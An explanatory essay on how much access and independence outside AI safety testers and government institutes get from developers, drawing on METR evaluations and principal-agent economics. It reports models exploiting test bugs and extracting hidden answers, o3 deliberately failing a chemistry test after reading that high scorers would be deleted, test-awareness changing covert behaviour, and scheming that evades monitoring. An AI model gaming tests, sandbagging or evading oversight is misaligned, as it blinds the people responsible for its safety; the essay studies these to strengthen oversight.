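# Access and independence for outside AI safety teams and government testers

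## Who tests AI systems from outside, and why are they kept apart from the developers?

Developers, the companies that train large AI models, test them for dangerous abilities before release, and since 2023 some have let outsiders do part of that testing. An outside safety team is any group, such as a contractor, nonprofit or government institute, that assesses a developer's models or practices but isn't part of the developer. The value of its assessment depends on its access and independence. Access is what the developer lets the team see. Independence is the team's freedom to choose its questions and methods, reach its own conclusions and publish them, without needing the developer's approval or fearing the loss of work or access.

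An evaluation from June 2026 shows how hard it is to have enough access or independence. OpenAI had given early access to a model called GPT-5.6 Sol to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the hours a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) ran its test suite but could not get a usable number because GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly exploited bugs in the tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

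METR did not endorse any of these figures, but it still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its outside assessment depended partly on the developer's own data.

OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught them. But if a later model produced fewer such incidents, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR wrote that telling these apart "requires deep access to internal systems", which a test before release does not provide. METR also had to submit its write-up to OpenAI's communications and legal staff for review. It reported that the review changed none of its conclusions,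 but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR asked readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

### Who pays the testers, and who lets them in

Developers invite contractors to test their systems and pay them for the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the usual terms. OpenAI offers every outside assessor direct payment or credits for using its models, regardless of the result, though some assessors decline. The sample contract refers to the assessor as "Supplier". OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular together as groups that published their work after OpenAI reviewed it, so a nonprofit that turns down the fee may still sign much the same confidentiality terms as a firm that accepts it.

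Non-profit evaluators get most of their funding from donations. METR lists foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds among its supporters. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so a non-profit evaluator can evidently grow without charging the companies it tests.

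If a company keeps a model on its own servers, outside testers need its consent to test the model before release, however they are funded. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve are labelled "Partnership". The other three are labelled "No company involvement", and they all concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download.

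Taxpayers, rather than developers, fund the government institutes, but these too have tested unreleased models by agreement. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI lists its work with both separately from its contracts with private assessors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026 that no law required third-party evaluations or set how extensive they must be; the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require them to.

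These categories overlap. UK AISI helps fund METR, a nonprofit, so a government institute can influence what gets tested without doing the testing. METR also has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

### Why not leave it to the developer?

Developers employ capable safety researchers, who know the models better than any visitor. The case for outsiders starts from what an employer can see. A benchmark score is a number, and everyone knows whether a model shipped on its release date. Good safety work mostly shows up as something that failed to happen. A careless test that finds no danger looks, from the next office, just like a careful one that finds no danger. Pay and promotion will tend to follow what managers can measure, so a person responsible for both capability and safety has a reason to let safety slide, even if nobody ever tells them to. (Economists have a theory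 of when to split such tasks between different people, and it counts losses as well as gains.)

METR gives a similar reason for its existence, pointing to companies' incentives to build ever more capable systems, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* OpenAI gives a milder reason, which would hold even if everyone's incentives were perfect. It says that developers tend to confirm what they already believe about their systems, and that outsiders bring methods the developers did not think of.

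There is some evidence that developers' own accounts are too reassuring. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". An incentive to play down risk could explain this, but so could caution about trade secrets or progress that was faster than the people writing the report expected. One case cannot establish the motive.

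The drawback of separation is that an outside team, which does not build the model, lacks much of what the developers know or must spend time and money to learn it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that most research happens inside the leading companies and that outsiders struggle to tell even how fast it is moving.

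### The parts of independence

Every evaluator claims to be independent, but the term covers at least six things, and a team can have some of them without the others.

A developer can influence outside testing by choosing the questions. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it by further training. It asked outside assessors to review its experiments rather than run their own, because few groups outside the big companies have the equipment. OpenAI had therefore picked the question, though the arrangement was probably a sensible use of everyone's time, and the assessors' comments did change the experiments.

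Developers readily let outside testers choose their methods on paper, but a deadline can take that choice away. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure that it got four days and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio applies that standard, with additions of its own, to every assessment it makes, but the standard cannot make a developer wait if only evaluators have adopted it.

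Control of conclusions and the right to publish were separate in the Anthropic investigation. McCandlish said METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish. According to METR's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether a finding depended on them. OpenAI's sample contract appears stricter. It counts the assessor's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information and requires written approval before publication.

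A tester's funding is secure if it continues after the tester reports an unwelcome finding. METR comes close to this, but as NPR noted, it has disclosed that free computing and work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

The last part of independence is having no stake in the developer, and this is where the field is weakest. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer for weeks or months. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Ties can also be personal. METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and it disclosed in one report that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI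 Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues more broadly that evaluators as a group are closely tied to the industry and to charities from the effective altruism movement, a major source of money for AI safety. One of its examples is the evaluator Guidelight, whose chief executive used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor.

A tester's career history is not enough to show that their findings are biased. Robin Bloomfield, who worked in nuclear safety before advising the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies. That seems right, so a rule against all past ties would exclude many of the people able to do the work. His point is a weaker defence of present ties, such as a second contract with the same client.

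### Four kinds of access

There are also different kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms for them from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box", for access to everything that surrounds a model. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, quoted by a commenter under the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, gives an early example of the most limited kind.

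| Access | What the team gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | It can send inputs to the model and read the outputs, nothing more | Google let outside groups query a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for a number of weeks |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information | A tester sees the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and uses it to steer an attack |
| White-box | Full access to weights, architecture and internal activations | A tester retrains the model to see whether a harmful ability lies dormant in it |
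| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, documents, internal test results, staff | METR studied Anthropic's training-compute figures and interviewed about 15 key staff |

The last row describes a different kind of access, not a higher level of the same kind. A team with a full copy of the weights can do almost anything to the model and still not know whether the test questions were in its training data, while a team with every internal document but no model cannot run any tests. Casper and colleagues explain that each kind of access permits techniques that the other does not.

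Real arrangements mix these types of access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could query the finished model and a variant it calls "railfree", which is mostly black-box work. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. This fits best under grey-box access because developers often keep that text from ordinary users. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire, which added a little outside-the-box access. Such answers can help, though they rest on the developer's word. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" with raising METR's confidence that its results on an earlier model, GPT-5, were not misleading.

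### How the two aims can conflict

The companies being tested control evaluators' access to their systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings has to wonder whether it will be invited back, and that worry can influence what it publishes even if no company ever retaliates.

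Closeness to a developer may also soften a tester's judgement. Deep access means weeks of working alongside the developer's staff, depending on their help and probably coming to like them. METR is candid about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes held back an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a shaky claim is ordinary good practice, but readers can't check whether it would have dropped an equally shaky claim that flattered a company.

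Both of these are hypotheses about how people behave, and they may be false or hold only under some arrangements. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation gives one reason to doubt that access and independence simply trade off against each other. METR knew about the model's misbehaviour inside OpenAI from what OpenAI told it, and deeper access to internal systems could have let it check that account. The Anthropic investigation is a more direct test of whether closeness weakens independence. METR had internal data over about 11 weeks and met frequently with two of the company's researchers, and it still reported that Anthropic's public account understated what was going on.

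That is encouraging, but Anthropic may have had little reason to object to the findings. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and Anthropic's chief executive had spent the autumn urging the industry to slow down. The company was also planning to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may not mind hearing that its models are improving twice as fast as before. A finding that Anthropic badly wanted to keep quiet would be a harder test of METR's independence, but because of the redactions, outsiders can't know whether the full report contained one.

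## When does separation lose more than it gains?

The usual economic argument for giving safety work and capability work to different people comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They consider an employer who wants an agent to do several things but can measure only some of them. For example, if a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, the teachers work harder on the basic skills that the tests cover, but some of that effort comes at the expense of things the tests miss, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Critics of such schemes prefer a flat salary, and Holmstrom and Milgrom work out when a flat salary is better.

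Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning applies fairly directly to an AI company. Suppose a researcher splits her attention between capability work and safety work, and only the total tires her. The company pays α₁ per unit of measured capability work and α₂ per unit of measured safety work. She gives her next hour to whichever pays more, so she will do both only if α₁ = α₂. If nobody can measure the safety work, α₂ is zero, and any bonus for capability work, however small, pulls all her attention away from safety. A company that wants both has to set α₁ to zero as well and pay her a fixed wage. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and, up to that amount, don't mind how they divide it. Real researchers do care what they work on, so a capability bonus probably pulls them in the same direction, but less strongly.

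A company that pays a fixed wage loses any extra capability work a bonus would have produced. It can avoid that loss by splitting the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical workers and many small tasks, and show that each task should be the responsibility of one worker. One worker should get all the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and work harder, while the other should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker bonuses and a lighter load. OpenAI's offer to pay outside assessors the same whatever they find is consistent with this result.

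The argument doesn't require the second worker to be outside the company, though. A safety department with its own managers and pay scheme would do. Holmstrom and Milgrom even cite field evidence that favors keeping work in-house when it is hard to measure. Among electronics firms, difficulty in measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. They also assume that the employer wants both tasks done well. If a developer's leaders care too little about safety, rearranging their staff won't help much, and the case for an outside team needs a different argument.

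### The assumption that fails

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour spent on a task counts the same whichever of the two workers spends it. They acknowledge that they leave out any way in which doing one task helps with another. They add in a footnote that, in their theory, the assignment of jobs does not change what the employer knows.

Both simplifications fail for AI testing because the safety task requires knowledge that the capability task produces. The people who trained a model know what data went in, which training runs misbehaved and which odd behaviours they tried to train away. They learned this as a by-product of building the model. An outsider starts without this knowledge and so finds less in an hour of testing.

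An earlier part of the same paper shows which way this pushes. With two tasks, only one of them measurable, the best bonus for the measurable task depends on

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other. When the tasks compete for the agent's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be small. When work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, the second term becomes an addition, and the bonus should be larger. Holmstrom and Milgrom do not extend this to dividing jobs between two people, but it suggests that one well-informed person doing both jobs can be worth having, even with imperfect incentives.

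They also warn that some tasks can't be separated at all. A factory worker can always work faster by taking less care, and no employer can assign the care to someone else. Some safety work is like this. An outside tester can look for the effects of a careless training run, but can't supply the care the developer should have taken during it.

### Supervisors who side with the supervised

A better reason to put testers outside the company is that insiders may not report what they find. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies this problem with three parties: a principal who wants information, a supervisor who collects it and an agent whose work the supervisor checks. In outside AI testing, the principal is the public or a government, the supervisor is the testing team and the agent is the developer.

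In Tirole's example, a factory engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the owner. If the engineer and the worker can't do each other favours, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves him no reason to lie, and learn everything he knows. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer under-reports, because a low count earns the worker more money and the two can share the gain. If the owner has no other evidence about quality, the reports are then worthless to her and she would do better not to hire the engineer. Tirole notes that this extreme result doesn't always hold. An owner who eventually sees some sign of the true quality can tie the engineer's pay to it.

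The favours are seldom cash, because cash is easy to use as evidence. Tirole's examples include mutual affection, a quiet life on the shop floor and jobs that defence contractors give to the officials who dealt with them. A contractor can say that it hired the official for his talent. For a team that tests AI systems, the obvious favour is an invitation to test the developer's next system. Tirole says that much of his evidence is casual observation, and field studies of inspectors and auditors are a better guide to how common such favours are.

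According to Tirole, long relationships make such deals easier to keep, so organisations sometimes rotate their supervisors or hire consultants. Consultants, he says, are expensive and often have limited access to first-hand information, but they have less time to come to owe favours to the people they assess. The choice between an arm's-length tester and an embedded one is very similar. The supervisor's relationship with the principal could also keep him honest, but Tirole thinks it is often weaker than his relationship with the agent, because the agent knows what the supervisor saw and the principal does not. Likewise, a developer knows what its testers found, while the public generally knows only what they published.

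The engineer in this story still counts the faulty pieces. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a case in which the supervisor agrees in advance to stop looking. For AI testing, this would mean that getting too close to a developer can reduce what a team finds as well as what it reports. This can happen without a corrupt bargain, because a tester who likes the staff may not ask an awkward follow-up question.

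### More than one pair of eyes

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that when regulators may put their own interests first, splitting tasks and ways of monitoring among several of them can protect against capture by the regulated firm. Each regulator then has less discretion to use in the firm's favor, and competition between regulators makes collusion easier to prevent. The result assumes that the secret deals regulators offer are "safe", meaning that the firm would accept them whatever its private circumstances.

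Dividing the work causes problems when knowledge is scarce. If one team tests for biological risks and another reads the training logs, neither may notice that something odd in the logs explains an odd test result. Each team also has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, so the developer's staff must explain them twice.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason for using more than one investigator. It assumes that investigators can be paid only according to the decision that follows, not for the information they find. Suppose one neutral investigator has to look for reasons both for and against releasing a model. If she finds strong evidence on both sides, it may cancel out and leave the decision where it would have been if she had found nothing. Her employer then can't reward her for finding both without also rewarding her for not looking. With two investigators,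 one paid if the decision favours release and the other if it goes against, each has a reason to look for evidence.

On this view, a developer's staff could argue for release while an outside team argued against, and the outside team's bias would be useful. But advocates have a motive to hide evidence that hurts their side, and here the developer holds nearly all the evidence. An outside team eager to find faults still can't find them in logs it isn't allowed to read. Outside assessors paid a flat fee also lack the incentive the theory relies on, though some may have a similar one because they want a reputation for finding faults.

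### A worked example

A simple calculation helps weigh these opposing arguments. The chance that outsiders learn of a real fault in a model is p × q, where p is the chance that a team finds the fault and q is the chance that a fault, once found, is reported in full to people outside the developer. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) analyses a similar choice between an adviser who shares a leader's views but has poor information and one who is more biased but knows more.

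All the numbers in this table are invented. The arm's-length team queries the model from outside. The scoped on-site team works at the developer, but only on agreed questions and with the systems needed to answer them. The team in the last two rows can see whatever an ordinary employee can.

| Team | p (finds the fault) | q (reports it in full) | p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.255 |
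| Arm's-length | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Scoped on-site | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Employee's access | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Employee's access, with protected publication rights | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The arm's-length team barely beats the in-house one. It finds about 35% as many faults (0.30 / 0.85), and it needs to find at least 32% as many (0.30 / 0.95) for its higher reporting rate to make up the difference. If its p fell from 0.30 to 0.26, separation would lose more than it gained. The same would happen if the developer were more candid. With an in-house q of 0.50, the in-house team would score 0.425 and easily beat the arm's-length team, though not the scoped on-site one.

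Deeper access increases the value as long as p grows by a larger factor than q shrinks. Moving from arm's length to a scoped on-site team doubles p and divides q by about 1.19, so the value rises from 0.285 to 0.48. Moving from there to an employee's access multiplies p by 1.33 but divides q by 1.45, so the value falls to 0.44. Comparing percentages instead of factors is misleading when the changes are large. The last step lowers the value even though p rises by 33% and q falls by only 31%.

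Suppose, as in the last row, that a contract gives the team a protected right to publish, and that this raises its q from 0.55 to 0.85. Its value rises to 0.68, which makes it the best choice. It would overtake the scoped team at any q above 0.60. The same protection wouldn't restore the scoped team's lead, because that team finds only 60% of faults and so can't score above 0.60 even if it reports every one.

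So with these numbers, the best amount of access depends on the publication terms, and someone who settled access first might grant too little. The terms matter even if the testers are perfectly honest. Anthropic's redactions lowered q for METR's report, however candid METR was. A right to publish would have addressed that, but it would do less about a tester who goes easy on people he has come to like.

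### Where the example breaks down

Nobody knows p or q for any real team. To calculate p, you would need to know how many faults there were, including the ones everyone missed, and to calculate q, you would need a list of the findings that never came out. Experiments that compare testers with different levels of access give some idea of how p changes. A developer could also plant known faults and count how many a team catches, although planted faults may be easier to find than the ones nobody thought of. It is harder to imagine a good experiment for q.

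Faults also differ in severity. Suppose a model has nine trivial faults and one that could help somebody build a weapon. A team that finds and reports only the trivial ones scores 0.9, and a team that finds and reports only the dangerous one scores 0.1, but almost anyone would prefer the second team. Weighting each fault by the harm it could do would fix this, and would probably also lower q for teams with deep access, since a developer has most reason to resist publication of the worst findings. The calculation also omits false alarms, which a team with little access may raise more often because it can't check its suspicions against internal records.

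A government or developer could use several of the teams in the table instead of choosing one. If the arm's-length and scoped on-site teams worked separately, and their chances of reporting a given fault were independent, at least one would report it with probability 1 − (0.715 × 0.52), or about 0.63. That is well above the on-site team's 0.48 and close to the 0.68 of the team with an employee's access and protected rights. The gain depends on the teams using different methods or looking in different places. If the arm's-length team reported only faults that the on-site team also reported, adding it would gain nothing. A second team might also raise the first one's q, because it is riskier to keep quiet about a fault that another group may publish.

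The example also assumes that closeness lowers q, but closeness might sometimes raise it. Better access to evidence would have let METR confirm and publish some of the unflattering claims it held back as hard to defend, or given it good reason to drop them.

The hardest problem for the last row of the table is that a change in q may also change p. A developer that expects a team to publish what it finds may show it less, and staff may become guarded in interviews or put less in writing. In the example, the team with protected rights does better than the scoped team only while its p stays above about 0.56 (0.48 / 0.85). If the developer responded to the publication clause by cutting access so much that p fell from 0.80 to 0.50, the value would drop to 0.425, below the 0.48 achieved without the clause. A developer that can withdraw access at will can do this without breaking any promise about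 publication, so a right to publish is worth much more if access is also guaranteed.

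## What do outside safety teams need to see?

A team's chance of finding a fault, the p in the worked example, depends largely on what the developer lets it see. Suppose a tester asks a model to write a program that breaks into a server, and the program doesn't work. Perhaps the model lacks the skill, but perhaps its safety training kept it from helping fully, a filter removed the useful part of its answer, it detected the test and performed below its ability, or the tester wrote a poor prompt. These explanations can look the same from outside. Most of what outside teams ask for would help them rule out one of them.

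*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the requests into access to the model, information about the model and time to evaluate it. It argues that more of each would reduce both false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where a finding overstates the danger.

Limited access can cause false negatives. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who samples 500 answers has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never seeing it. If she could read the model's word probabilities and knew which answer to look for, she could calculate how likely it is without having to sample it. Limited access can also cause false positives. A tester with no time to repeat a test may mistake a fluke for a regular behavior. A tester who has only the model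 without the released product's filters may show that it gives dangerous instructions, without knowing that the filters would block them.

### The model

Developers commonly add classifiers to a released model, which are separate programs that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. Testers who can switch these off learn what the model would do for an attacker who got past them. Otherwise, they have to assume that the classifiers will block attacks. A developer may hesitate to allow this access because a criminal could do more with an unfiltered model, or with a list of prompts that got past the classifiers.

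Switching off the filters doesn't remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. To remove those, testers need a helpful-only model, which lacks this training, or the right to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Without either, they must assume that nobody will remove the refusals, which is a poor assumption if the weights might leak or if customers can fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Developers worry that a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack, or that the training examples that removed the refusals could leak.

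The chain of thought helps to show whether the model tried. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test from a 2025 project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI's o3 model read a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted, worked out the correct answers, and then deliberately submitted a failing score. A tester who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry. Developers guard the chain of thought because a competitor with enough of it could train a model to imitate the reasoning. Charnock and colleagues class the chain of thought as black-box access, along with helpful-only models and earlier checkpoints, so two teams that report "black-box access" may have seen very different things.

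Testers with access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) can look for information the model represents but doesn't write down. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users' politics. Sample conversations can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If a classifier couldn't tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander, though the classifier might just be a poor one. Testers without this access have to assume that the model behaves on untested prompts much as it did on the tested ones.

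Anyone who steals a model's weights has a copy of the model, and even partial internal data can reveal its architecture. Testers can do much of their white-box testing, which examines a model's internals, without holding a copy. Still, Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluators had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Earlier training checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared and whether it later went away. Testers who have only the final model must assume that its history doesn't matter. Developers may object to sharing checkpoints because they reveal how training went, and because testing many of them produces a lot of raw reasoning text.

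### What the developer knows

Testers can use training data to find out what a model had the chance to learn and whether it had already seen their test questions. Without it, they must assume that a high score reflects skill and not memory. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, the developer lists the topics it excluded and the dual-use topics it kept, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses. At the middle level, the developer estimates how much dual-use material got through its filters, and at the highest, it lets testers search the dataset under controls. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no leading developer had gone beyond the lowest level.

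The reward design, which is how training scores a model's behaviour, shows what the developer was in effect encouraging. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example from Facebook. Around 2017, its system for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about this at the start. Without access to the reward design, outsiders have to assume that the developer rewarded what it meant to reward. Cen and Alur also call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product, which explains why companies guard it.

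Internal test results help outsiders choose tests that the developer hasn't run. They can also show whether the developer reported only its better runs or tested the model only with safeguards on. Instead of sharing results, a developer may offer only an attestation, a formal statement that something is true. OpenAI, for instance, attested to METR that its internal findings did not contradict METR's. Full transcripts would let testers judge the results for themselves instead of assuming that the developer's summary was fair, but transcripts may contain hazardous details about pathogens or ways around the safeguards.

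Incident reports and logs of internal use show what a model has done in real work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. Without that access, testers have to assume that the developer noticed every serious incident and told them about it. METR faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers may also examine the wrong system, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call "portfolio blindness" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. For example, an auditor may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss an internal tool with wider permissions. Developers have reason to be careful with logs, which can contain private data and unreleased research.

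Details of safeguards include how the filters are built, the thresholds at which they act, and the weaknesses the developer already knows about. Without these details, testers must assume that real attackers will know no more than the testers do. OpenAI and Anthropic have given such details to UK AISI and CAISI. Leaked details would help attackers, so a developer may be more willing to share them with a government institute than with a small nonprofit.

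Testers can learn things from a company's engineers that documents don't show. A release checklist may look thorough even though the staff know that everyone skips half of it, and a tester who can't ask them has to assume that practice matches policy. Engineers can also save testers work by sharing the settings for fine-tuning a large model, which can take weeks or months to get right. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, stresses that outside assessment can't replace the work of internal teams. But engineers' time is scarce, and an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry what she learns from one to another.

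### Time and computing power

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Evaluators with no time before release test the public product as any customer would, and any harm may begin before they report. With one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

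A longer test ties up the developer's staff and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the test, so the version testers studied for a month may differ from the one it releases.

Computing power determines how many attempts fit into that time. In the earlier example, 3,000 answers instead of 500 would cut the chance of a miss from 61% to about 5%. A team that runs out of computing power has to assume that more attempts would have found nothing new. To provide more, the developer has to take capacity from its own work or its customers.

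Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

They allow at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2 and more for AL3, and they think developers could offer AL2 now. They also think the levels match three standards in the European code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods), but accept that others may read the code differently.

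Different kinds of access permit different techniques, so more of one rarely makes up for the lack of another. A team with four days, for example, can't read a thousand pages of documents. But one kind can sometimes partly make up for another, as when access to word probabilities lets a team with little time get precise estimates from fewer samples.

### How much confidence an auditor can claim

Brundage and colleagues ask how much access an auditor needs to justify a given conclusion, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels.

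| Level | Length and typical access | A conclusion it could support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, chain of thought, filters off, some private information | "We found no evidence in three weeks that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that take skill to bring out; documents that don't match practice; any deliberate concealment |
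| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | "We reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure" | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | "There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
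| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | "The company is keeping to the agreed limits, even if it is trying to evade them" | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, but call these figures very uncertain. Some of the authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which might be hired for some of this work.

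The levels matter most when an auditor finds nothing wrong, because a reassuring conclusion requires deep access. A tester who gets a working cyberattack out of a model through ordinary queries has shown that the model can produce one, and she doesn't need AAL-3 to reach that conclusion.

### When a model recognises a test

For a model's behaviour in tests to be reassuring, the model must also act the same way after release. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers can rely on this less and less, because models increasingly show evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when they are being tested. In UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which O'Brien cites, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

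Evaluation awareness is a problem for testers only if it changes what a model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether it does by editing o3's reasoning. When they removed the model's speculation about being in a test, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers need to be able to edit a model's reasoning to run this experiment, so they could not do it if they could only send prompts and read answers.

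Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model had written down. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to get activations by default wherever they have reason to suspect such awareness. It also wants them to have any tool that the developer's own testers use to suppress it, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need the tool.

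The o3 figures support a weaker claim than Apollo Research's position that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. With its awareness intact, o3 still took covert actions about 13% of the time, so a black-box tester would have caught it misbehaving but underestimated the rate by nearly half. The test would still have been useful despite this serious error. The greater danger is a model that misbehaves rarely and recognises tests well, because its measured rate could fall to zero.

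### Faults that the final version hides

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a separate argument that the finished model may be the wrong thing to test. Its concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to Apollo Research, a scheming model escapes detection only if it avoids visibly bad actions while people can oversee it and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict what it would do elsewhere. A partly trained model might fail at one of these and be detected. By the end of training it may have learned to do both, in which case testing the final checkpoint would be too late to detect the scheming.

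Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine the training run itself. The simplest way is to test earlier checkpoints. The developer can run the outsiders' tests and send back the results, or let the outsiders query the checkpoints so they can follow up anything odd. A deeper inspection covers the training examples, practice tasks and rewards. It can show whether training actually rewarded a model for scheming, which checkpoint tests can't establish.

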